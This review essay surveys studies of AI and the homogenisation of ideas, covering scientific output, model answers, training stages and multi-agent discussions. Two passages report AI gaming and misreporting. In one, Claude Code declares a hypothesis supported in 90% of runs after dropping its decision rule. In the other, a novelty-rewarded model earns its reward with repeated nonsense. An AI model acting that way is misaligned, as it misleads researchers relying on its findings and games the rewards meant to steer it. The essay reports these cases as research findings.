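Liu Xia's article *AI与人* (刘霞, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of more than 400,000 research papers in the Web of Science database. The study found that after ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers each, and the papers became more similar in content and style.

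We would expect this combination if AI helped each scientist while narrowing the whole pool, but the number of articles per author can also rise without anyone writing more. If two researchers who each write one paper a year add each other as coauthors, each is credited with two papers a year, although the total is unchanged. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) finds that social and behavioural scientists who write with AI gained coauthors after 2022 but also published more papers on their own, so larger teams can't be the whole explanation.

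Greater similarity may also depend on who uses AI. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares scientists' papers with their own earlier work. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points among first authors outside English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points among first authors in English-speaking countries. If a chatbot helps a chemist in Seoul write the kind of English that journals expect, her style will be more like everyone else's, but more people may be able to read her ideas.

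Grant proposals are a better place to look for changes in ideas, because they describe research that nobody has done yet. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 funded projects from two American agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Between 2021 and 2025, the use of language models was associated with less original ideas, which often repeated earlier projects, and with a narrower range of ideas overall. This is closer to homogenisation than a fashion for certain words is. But applicants short of time or new ideas may be more likely to use a chatbot, in which case their proposals might have been unoriginal anyway.

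Hegde and colleagues could compare American patents with their European twins, but ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once, so stories and papers have no obvious equivalent to compare against. Following the same authors over time controls for lasting differences between them, such as skill or first language, but someone may still start using AI because they already plan to write more, or to write about something safer.

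### The topics that scientists study

Scientists used AI for research long before chatbots, for example to find tumours in medical images or predict the shapes of proteins. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Most of the AI in these papers is older machine learning. The results for the period since ChatGPT point the same way as the earlier ones but are preliminary.

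To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. On a sample labeled by experts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of AI papers the model found with the share of papers it labeled as AI that were correct. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. It would have missed papers that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

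Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also led their first project 1.4 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues computed an embedding for each paper and compared the diameters of the areas covered by equal-sized samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller fields.

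Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds", in which many people follow one famous result without building on each other's work. Two papers that don't cite each other are usually further apart in topic than two that do, but the closest pairs without a citation between them are much closer than the closest pairs with one. So some of these researchers may be duplicating work they don't know about.

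Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists to topics with plenty of data. How much AI researchers used on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but hardly at all to the topic's popularity or funding. The common source here is the data AI needs, more than the AI itself. This resembles the earlier concentration of AI researchers on a few datasets, and it would mean that fewer people study questions with little data, such as how life began.

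Selection could explain much of the individual advantage, because well-funded and ambitious scientists may be more likely to try AI and would have done well without it. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. The definition of an AI user may also contribute, since the career comparison included anyone who had published an AI paper. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of counting as an AI user, while someone with 5 papers would have a 5% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect.

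Selection also affects the result on topics, because papers that share any method may be more alike than papers that don't. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, probably cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of science, but few people would conclude that the microscope had narrowed science. It would help to know whether AI papers cluster more tightly than papers that share another new method. Part of the 4.63% may also reflect wording, since many AI abstracts contain phrases such as "neural network", which affect their embeddings.

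Even if AI papers are narrower as a group, science as a whole may not be. AI is used in 0.75% of papers, so only about one in 18,000 pairs of papers consists of two AI papers. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the effect on science as a whole therefore depends mostly on how different AI papers are from other papers, and on what their authors would have studied without AI. But the 0.75% is an average since 1980, and AI use has grown so fast that pairs of AI papers are much more common in recent work.

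### AI agents as data analysts

Scientists studying the same topic can analyse it differently. In a many-analyst study, several teams answer one question with the same data, which shows how much the answer depends on the teams' analytical choices. In one example, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

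In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two AI agents that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each did the whole analysis 20 times, with identical instructions and no memory of earlier runs. The researchers compared these runs with 20 randomly chosen teams from the 73 human teams. A team or agent usually tried several statistical models, which differed in, for example, the countries included and the measure of immigration.

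| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of statistical models per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Results with no clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Results in which immigration lowers support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Results in which immigration raises support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse. This is evidence, at least for this question, against the fear that AI agents will all analyse data in one standard way. For most types of policy, the agents' estimates were also spread over a range similar to the human teams'.

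But the number of models per run measures only variety within a run. If all 20 runs tried the same 53 models, the group would have no more variety than a single run. The researchers also compared the models in pairs, but they pooled the models from all the runs in a group, so this measure mixes variety within runs with variety between them.

Some details do suggest uniformity between runs. Codex used the same basic statistical method, ordinary least squares, in 95% of its runs. Both agents planned at least 12 combinations of policy and immigration measure in every run, whereas only 40% of the human teams did. When the agents combined several policies into one overall score, they seemed to choose a more uniform set of policies than people did. Claude Code rarely found that immigration raised support, whereas about a fifth of the human results showed that it did.

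The agents could also search the web without restriction, and the 73-team study is well known, so some of the agents' variety may have come from methods that people had already published. A new question with no published methods to draw on would be a harder test. The agents worked alone, while many social scientists would choose the approach themselves and use an agent to carry it out.

In another test, the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It did this mostly by leaving out the rule for deciding what counted as support. If many researchers gave their agents similar instructions, they could publish the same conclusion even if their agents had analysed the data differently.

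## Whether AI models give the same answers as one another

If everyone's ideas grow alike because everyone uses one chatbot, the obvious remedy is for people to use different ones. Suppose people divide themselves evenly among k chatbots. Two people picked at random use the same chatbot 1/k of the time, so the average difference between their answers is

W/k + B(1 − 1/k).

Here W is the average difference between two answers from the same chatbot, and B is the average difference between answers from two different chatbots. With four chatbots, three-quarters of all pairs of answers come from different chatbots, so the pool's variety depends mostly on B. If B is no larger than W, using chatbots from different firms adds no variety.

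In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of difference using requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. They selected 100 requests with many possible good answers and collected 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models. They reported on 25 models in detail.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a set of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

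In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked AI models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How much of the hivemind survives

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this example by having an AI model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The percentages total more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. In answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

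The models therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main clusters. The flat map was misleading because such maps discard most of the information in the embeddings, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' data they kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. Time was also an unusually favourable example because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tested.

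Even with this correction, the models' answers are much alike. If 90% of answers use a river, at least 81% of pairs of answers share that image. Much of the variety also came from five models that often gave several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.9. But the rare metaphors matter for making answers more varied, because a model that already produces them occasionally may produce them more often with a different prompt.

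The critique also weakens the case for treating a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, they still scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which ideas were different.

The evidence that models repeat one another is weaker than the evidence that each repeats itself. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the rate for pairs of different ideas. Average similarity between different models' answers started at 0.71, about the typical score for two different ideas.

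Jiang also counted how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to each request, and the average was about eight. It would be one if no two models shared ideas and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models' ideas therefore overlap somewhat, but nobody knows what the average would be for 25 people answering independently.

The biggest gap in the original study is that it didn't compare the models with people. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

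Their critique refutes the description of two clusters and the claim that 0.8 proves that answers share an idea. It confirms that models strongly favour one metaphor, but does not settle whether people would give more varied answers. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version they quote, and says that the comparison with unrelated requests only gives a sense of scale.

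### Models compared with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on three creativity tests. *PNAS Nexus* published the paper in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The main analysis used seven models, each from a different company. The table shows the average difference between two respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus cosine similarity.

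| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on every test, although their average originality was close to people's. The form of the answers may explain part of the gap in similarity. When Wenger and Kenett compared only the one-word uses for objects, the gap shrank by about half, but the models' answers were still clearly more alike.

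Models from the same company were hardly more alike than models from different ones. Five of Meta's Llama models had an average difference of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models. The small gap suggests that whatever makes models alike is mostly common to the whole industry, although PsyPost reports a more pronounced similarity within companies in the published version. The seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could be either more alike or less alike.

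In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models listed unusual uses, the average difference between companies' answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang's 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues didn't control for length, and if newer models write longer lists of uses, their lists are more likely to overlap.

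### Similar meaning in different forms

The apparent trend also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, scored answers from 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. The average embedding distance between two answers to the same request was 0.101 when they came from the same model and 0.176 when they came from different models.

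Qiu and colleagues emphasise how small both numbers are beside the 0.895 for randomly chosen answers. This is again a weak comparison, because most of those answers respond to different requests. By the formula at the start of this section, people split evenly among the 18 models would produce a pool with a diversity of about 0.17, or 70% more than if they all used one typical model. Using different models can therefore make the pool considerably more varied in relative terms, even if it remains much less varied than people's own ideas.

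The models' answers differed more in form than in meaning. Each model had characteristic ways of opening and closing an answer, for example, and they varied in how rich their vocabulary was and whether they used headings. Two people who consult different chatbots could therefore get much the same advice in texts that look quite different.

Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61. Among 15 models from five families, the difference between families fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026 when measured with embeddings, but rose by almost 10% when measured with the sentence method. Models may therefore be converging on broad themes while the details of their answers diverge.

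Over the same period, each model became more repetitive. The difference between a model's own answers fell on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed.

Agreement between models also varies with the task. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) finds that replies to chat messages differ much more between models than within a model, with a similarity of 0.44 to 0.60 between models compared with 0.75 to 0.78 within a model.

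### Chatbots compared with web search

People also use chatbots to learn about subjects, and variety then means hearing about more aspects of a subject. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They worded each request in 200 ways, split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They calculated the effective number of different claims using the exponential of entropy, as the Vendi Score does.

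The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, made an average of 2,621 effectively different claims per topic. The top 40 pages of a Google search contained 3,110, or 18.7% more. The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly reports that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google; the correct figure is about 16%. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers' sampling method underestimated the variety of the search results.

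This compares everything a model says in response to 200 differently worded requests with everything on 40 web pages. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the result is more relevant to a population, whose members may read different pages, than to a single reader. The count also includes every distinct claim, even if it is false.

Letting models consult search results raised the effective number of claims, on average, from about 940 to about 1,600. Small models made more varied claims than large ones, perhaps because large models memorise the standard account more thoroughly. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues examined in more detail, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. If models from different companies share this bias, consulting several of them won't reveal what the English sources leave out.

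Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Qiu and colleagues found that models have become more repetitive, but they repeated identical requests, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording. The results may differ because newer models respond more to differences in wording. Wright's study measured each model's range separately, so it doesn't show whether different models cover the same range.

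### Why models repeat themselves and one another

Developers train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train it further to give useful answers. Models could become alike at either stage, or because of the settings that control how they choose words.

AI models may give similar answers because their training data overlaps. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections of web pages, such as those derived from Common Crawl. In an article from Duke University, Wenger says that commercial models have all been trained on "the entirety of the internet". If that text usually compares time to a river, every company's base model will learn that this is the usual comparison.

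But a base model also learns the unusual comparisons. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task, including summaries, mathematics and stories. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished versions.

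The next table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity were lost or regained at each training stage. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the third, it receives a reward when its answer passes a test, such as getting a sum right.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preferences | Rewards | Diversity left |
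|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Trained with rewards only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while imitating answers from two other AI models. The Instruct version imitated a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage but more in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both the data and the training method matter. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the Think version after its imitation stage.

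Individual training examples can also affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and people called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training.

Preference training can make a model's answers less varied because people tend to like what is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that people favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learns from these choices will give typical answers more often.

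Suppose two companies' base models are asked for a metaphor for time, and each answers "river" with probability 50%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 20%. Their answers match 38% of the time. If preference training in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, "river" rises to 66% and the answers match 50% of the time. If one model had instead started with "thief" at 50% and "river" at 30%, the same training would have slightly reduced the match rate, from 34% to 32%. Preference training thus makes different models agree more only if they already share the same most likely answer, which they may do because their training data overlap.

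Qiu and colleagues found that the answers of Olmo 3 and another open model, Tülu 3, became more alike during training. The average difference between the two models' answers was 0.252 after the imitation stage, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 at the end. This is direct evidence that preference training can make models' answers more alike, but it comes from a single pair of models. It also doesn't show that human taste is the cause, because some of Olmo's preference data came from judgments by other AI models.

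Sampling settings seem to matter less. The best known, temperature, controls how often a model chooses less likely words. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each word's probability before rescaling, which would exactly undo the squaring above if every answer were one word long. In a longer answer, this also raises the chance of unlikely words in places where only one word fits, so the text can stop making sense.

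Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for every version of Olmo 3, so settings can't explain the loss of diversity between versions. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method meant to keep high-temperature text coherent by excluding very unlikely words. In this test, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the result is little evidence about other remedies, because human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity.

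Some of the lost diversity was never useful. A base model's answers may differ partly because many of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

### What makes the answers more varied

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery". With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that an AI labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled. The new wordings also increased the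 variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models.

Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average difference between models' answers rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap between models and people. Telling models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from changing the standard instruction at all. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly finds that prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still cluster around digital technology.

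Another method, verbalized sampling, asks a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt requests five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities", and a program then picks one joke at random. But the probabilities may not add much. In a test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all the answers at once without probabilities worked about as well. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model's was 92% and 94%.

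Prompts that ask for different ideas help only the people who use them, unless the company adds them automatically, whereas changes in training can reach everyone. When the developers of Olmo 3 retrained the Think model on answers from more sources, it regained a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was to stop the Think model from reasoning before it answered. That didn't restore its diversity, but it is weak evidence about whether such prompts would.

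Developers can also reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps good but rare answers when selecting preference data, and another that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of correct answer on demand, which preserved the variety of its answers during later training in mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly uses special markers to call up different kinds of answer.

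More variety does not always make answers better. The version of Olmo 3 trained only with rewards kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the Think and Instruct versions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that some models' answers are more varied than the answers they are meant to imitate, and that training can correct both too much and too little variety.

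The best target for a model may be the range of answers people give. If every company reached it, each model would call time a river, a thief or a weaver as often as people do. Switching between models would then add no variety, but a thousand users of one model would still get as wide a range of answers as a thousand people would give on their own.

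## Groups of AI agents that read one another's output

Developers often have several AI agents work on a problem together, hoping the group will produce a wider range of ideas than one model would. If the agents are copies of the same model, they have a common source from the start, and reading one another's messages then exposes them to their peers' ideas as well.

Chen and colleagues, for example, used groups of three AI agents to write research proposals. The agents discuss a topic, such as robotics or reinforcement learning, for four rounds. On each agent's turn, a program prompts the model with the agent's role, the topic and the discussion so far. The agent can look up published papers before writing its contribution, which the program adds to the transcript. In the fifth round, one agent turns the discussion into a proposal with a title, hypothesis, method and experiment plan.

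The model behind an agent retains nothing between turns. The agent's memory is the text that the program puts into its next prompt, so researchers can control exactly what information each agent has about the others' work. They can keep two agents apart by leaving each one's messages out of the other's prompt.

In most tests, every agent was a copy of DeepSeek-V3. For each arrangement, 50 separate groups discussed each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals.

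### Roles and leaders

Chen and colleagues gave the agents different roles and compared the results. The table shows the Vendi Score for all the proposals from each arrangement, followed by average ratings out of 10 for a sample of 60. DeepSeek-V3 also did the rating.

| Roles in the group | Vendi Score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
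| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Researchers at different career stages | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students' proposals were the most varied but had the lowest average novelty rating. The interdisciplinary experts' proposals were the most alike and had the highest average rating.

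Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to authority. In groups with a leader, the collaborators began with phrases such as "Building on..." or "Excellent point..." in about 61% of discussions, and with words of disagreement in fewer than 1%. Their contributions also stayed closer to the leader's opening message than the students' contributions did to the first speaker's message.

But the groups with a leader had the second most varied proposals in the table, and the interdisciplinary experts, whose proposals varied least, had no leader. The experts came from the same three fields whatever the topic. "Clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their titles, so the experts may have steered many topics towards medicine. When the researchers measured variety within each topic, the students' lead over the experts shrank from 74% to 25% (2.76 compared with 2.20).

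The label "senior" doesn't seem to be the problem either. In a further test where all the groups were leaderless and only the prompt wording differed, senior researchers scored 3.02 within topics and junior ones 2.89.

There is better evidence that a leader narrows the proposals on a single topic. Groups with a leader scored 18% to 26% lower for variety than leaderless groups of senior researchers at each of three temperature settings. But the paper gives conflicting scores for the leaderless groups. Most comparisons put their score at about 3.1, but one implies 1.66, which would make the groups with a leader more varied. The lower figure almost exactly matches a score for GPT-5.1 elsewhere in the paper, so it may be a mix-up.

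These Vendi Scores are more useful for comparing arrangements than for counting ideas. If every pair among 50 proposals had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score would be 3.5, and proposals on the same topic in the same format can easily be that similar while suggesting different experiments. A score of about three therefore doesn't mean that 50 groups had only three ideas.

### Larger groups and fuller communication

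Chen and colleagues also report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. To calculate it, they divided the Vendi Score of the 50 proposals on a topic by the number of agents in each group. The Vendi Score rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32, and it rose for 17 of the 20 topics. If it had not changed, diversity per agent would still have fallen to 0.44.

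Groups of three and groups of seven each write one proposal, so there is little reason to expect the variety of the proposals to grow in proportion to group size. The result shows that extra agents add little variety for the resources they use, but not that larger groups have more similar ideas.

The paper's conclusion that dense communication makes agents converge too early is also less secure than it looks. Chen and colleagues recommend letting agents work independently first. Agents that wrote their first contributions without seeing anyone else's did begin with more varied ones. When a program shuffled the agents into new subgroups each round, they criticised one another more in the second half of the discussion.

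Those results describe what agents wrote during a discussion. Final proposals on the same topic were more alike, as measured by Vendi Score, when the agents had written blind first drafts.

| Agents | Everyone sees the whole discussion | Blind first drafts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 as interdisciplinary experts | 2.82 | 2.53 |

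The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance, but in the first row the blind drafts led to less variety on all 20 topics.

People benefit from writing alone first partly because they don't forget ideas while waiting to speak, and partly because each person knows different things. Neither reason applies to copies of one model, which forget nothing while they wait and all know the same things. Having them write alone first might even make separate groups more alike. Suppose each of three copies has a 70% chance of thinking of the same obvious idea. If each group adopts the first speaker's idea, 70% of groups end up with the obvious one. If all three copies write first and the group adopts the majority's idea, 78% do. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why discussions that start out varied lead different groups to similar proposals.

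### A thousand rounds of conversation

Those discussions lasted five rounds. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let conversations run for 1,000 rounds. Semantic collapse is a narrowing of meaning in exchanges between AI models whose weights, the numbers they learned in training, do not change. It differs from the damage that can occur when developers train a new model on an older one's output.

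Each conversation was between three copies of one model, with no set topic. The prompt gave each agent its name, the others' names, and the statement that they "exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules". In each round, the agents wrote messages in random order. If a separate model classified a message as meant for the others, they replied. The agents saw recent messages and older ones that a search program retrieved from their stored history. The researchers ran three conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

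They then computed an embedding for each ten-round block of text and measured its distance from the first block. In the second half of the conversations, the cosine distance averaged only 0.19 and had almost stopped growing.

Even a conversation that changed the subject every ten rounds would eventually stop getting further from where it started, so the levelling off is not in itself a sign of collapse. The low level is more informative, and two other measures also suggest some narrowing. When the researchers drew ten short snippets at random from the first third of a conversation, they were as varied as 7.2 completely different ones, and this fell very slightly to 7.0 in the last third. The researchers also sorted the text into topics by its words, without using embeddings, and found a larger fall. The effective number of topics in ten rounds went from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6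 in the last 100.

The agents kept using new words, which Kong and colleagues contrast with the lack of change in meaning. But most of the growth in vocabulary comes from the length of the text. After 500 rounds, the average conversation contained 3,572 different words, while drawing the same total number of words at random, with the same frequencies, would give 3,382.

To compare agents with people, the researchers took six discussions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had groups of agents discuss the same questions at the same length. The average distance from the start was 0.51 for the Reddit discussions and 0.37 for the agents' discussions. The Reddit discussions were also more than twice as varied within short stretches. Both gaps shrank somewhat but remained when the researchers adjusted for the larger number of participants in the Reddit discussions.

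A Reddit thread is an odd comparison for three agents in a closed conversation, because commenters have different life experiences and many answer the question without reading the other replies. Three friends stuck in a cabin for a month would be a closer comparison, and they might also become repetitive.

### Thirteen attempts to stop the narrowing

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of change, usually for 200 rounds. They varied the temperature, message length, prompts, the agents' memory, the number of agents and the software that ran the conversation. They also mixed models from different companies and used models with fewer safety restrictions. None of these changes reliably produced conversations that were both wider-ranging and coherent.

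Temperature had the largest effect on vocabulary. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 2, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, used about 36 times as many different words, while its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. But much of the text at a temperature of 2 was gibberish. The distance probably fell because embedding models give different stretches of gibberish similar embeddings, so we can't learn much from the drop about how coherent ideas narrow. Moderate temperatures generally produced the most movement within conversations.

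Another attempt used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for moving away from what the agents had said before. Separate conversations became more different from one another, but only because each got stuck on its own nonsense. One repeated variations on "next step" in English and Chinese. The model could easily earn the reward this way because its output didn't have to make sense.

The researchers also added unrelated passages to the prompts every 30 rounds. The conversation changed for a while and then returned to its old range. The program didn't save the passages in the agents' memory, so the agents had little chance to build on them. The study also didn't test relevant information, such as a new experimental result or a customer's complaint, which might change a discussion for longer.

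The tests found no reliable benefit, but that is also weak evidence that there was none. Most tests used three conversations per model, and several used only one model. In a separate check, the typical standard error for the difference between conversations was about 0.07 with three conversations and half that with six. The measure was often 0.2 to 0.3, so the researchers could easily have missed a useful improvement.

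### Interaction or repetition

The two papers differ on what causes the loss of diversity. Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to how agents interact rather than to a weakness in the models. But Kong and colleagues found that a single model that kept reading its own earlier output also moved away from its starting point and then slowed down, so a conversation can stall without other agents.

The papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues compare the final proposals of separate groups, while Kong and colleagues mainly follow the movement within one conversation. A set of committees could show little diversity between groups if they all recommended the same bridge after wide-ranging discussions, or little movement within groups if each discussed only one subject, even if every committee had a different one.

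The tasks also differ. The agents that wrote proposals had a topic, a deadline and access to published papers. The agents in the long conversations had no goal and no outside information, so they had no particular reason to change the subject. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether groups of agents can make discoveries.

Because Chen and colleagues changed the arrangement while keeping the same model, their results are good evidence that the arrangement matters. But their main comparisons are between different kinds of groups, so they can't show that interaction is the chief cause of the similarity. Some of their results suggest that the model matters about as much as the arrangement. When they replaced three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with one agent each from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the student groups' score within topics rose from 2.75 to 3.40. That increase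 is slightly larger than the gap between the students and the interdisciplinary experts when every agent was DeepSeek-V3.

A finding about Llama 3 suggests how both explanations could be right. Kong and colleagues examined its attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on for the next word. Some heads find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. This tendency grew modestly stronger as the conversation went on. This mechanism would work on any text in the prompt, whether the model or another agent wrote it. The arrangement of a group determines what text each agent reads, and the model determines how strongly the agent tends to repeat it.

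### Human findings tried on agents

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated the experiment in which Mason and Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for the most rewarding spot. They replaced the people with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each agent had 15 rounds and saw the guesses and scores of three neighbours. They tested the original study's eight networks on 60 maps of varying difficulty.

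People had done better when information had fewer steps to travel. The agents showed no clear effect of this kind until the researchers added a sentence to the first prompt telling each agent to choose its first guess at random. Adding that sentence raised the average score by more than three times the difference between networks with shorter and longer paths.

Without that sentence, the agents tended to start at the centre of the map. On the hardest maps, about 5% of spots scored at least 80 out of 100. Sixteen random guesses have a 56% chance of including one of those spots, compared with about 5% if all sixteen agents try the same place. If every agent makes the same first guess, they learn nothing new from their neighbours, however well the network connects them.

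The agents also used their neighbours' results differently from the simulated people in Lazer and Friedman's model, who copied the best solution they could see. In the study by He and colleagues, an agent's copying depended mostly on where its neighbours had searched and much less on how well they had scored. Two standard search programs, which weigh a spot's expected score against how little is known about it, did better than the language models.

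Some evidence favors partial connectivity. In 2024, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine things such as earth and water to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which everyone was always connected. Derex and Boyd got a similar result with students on a similar task.

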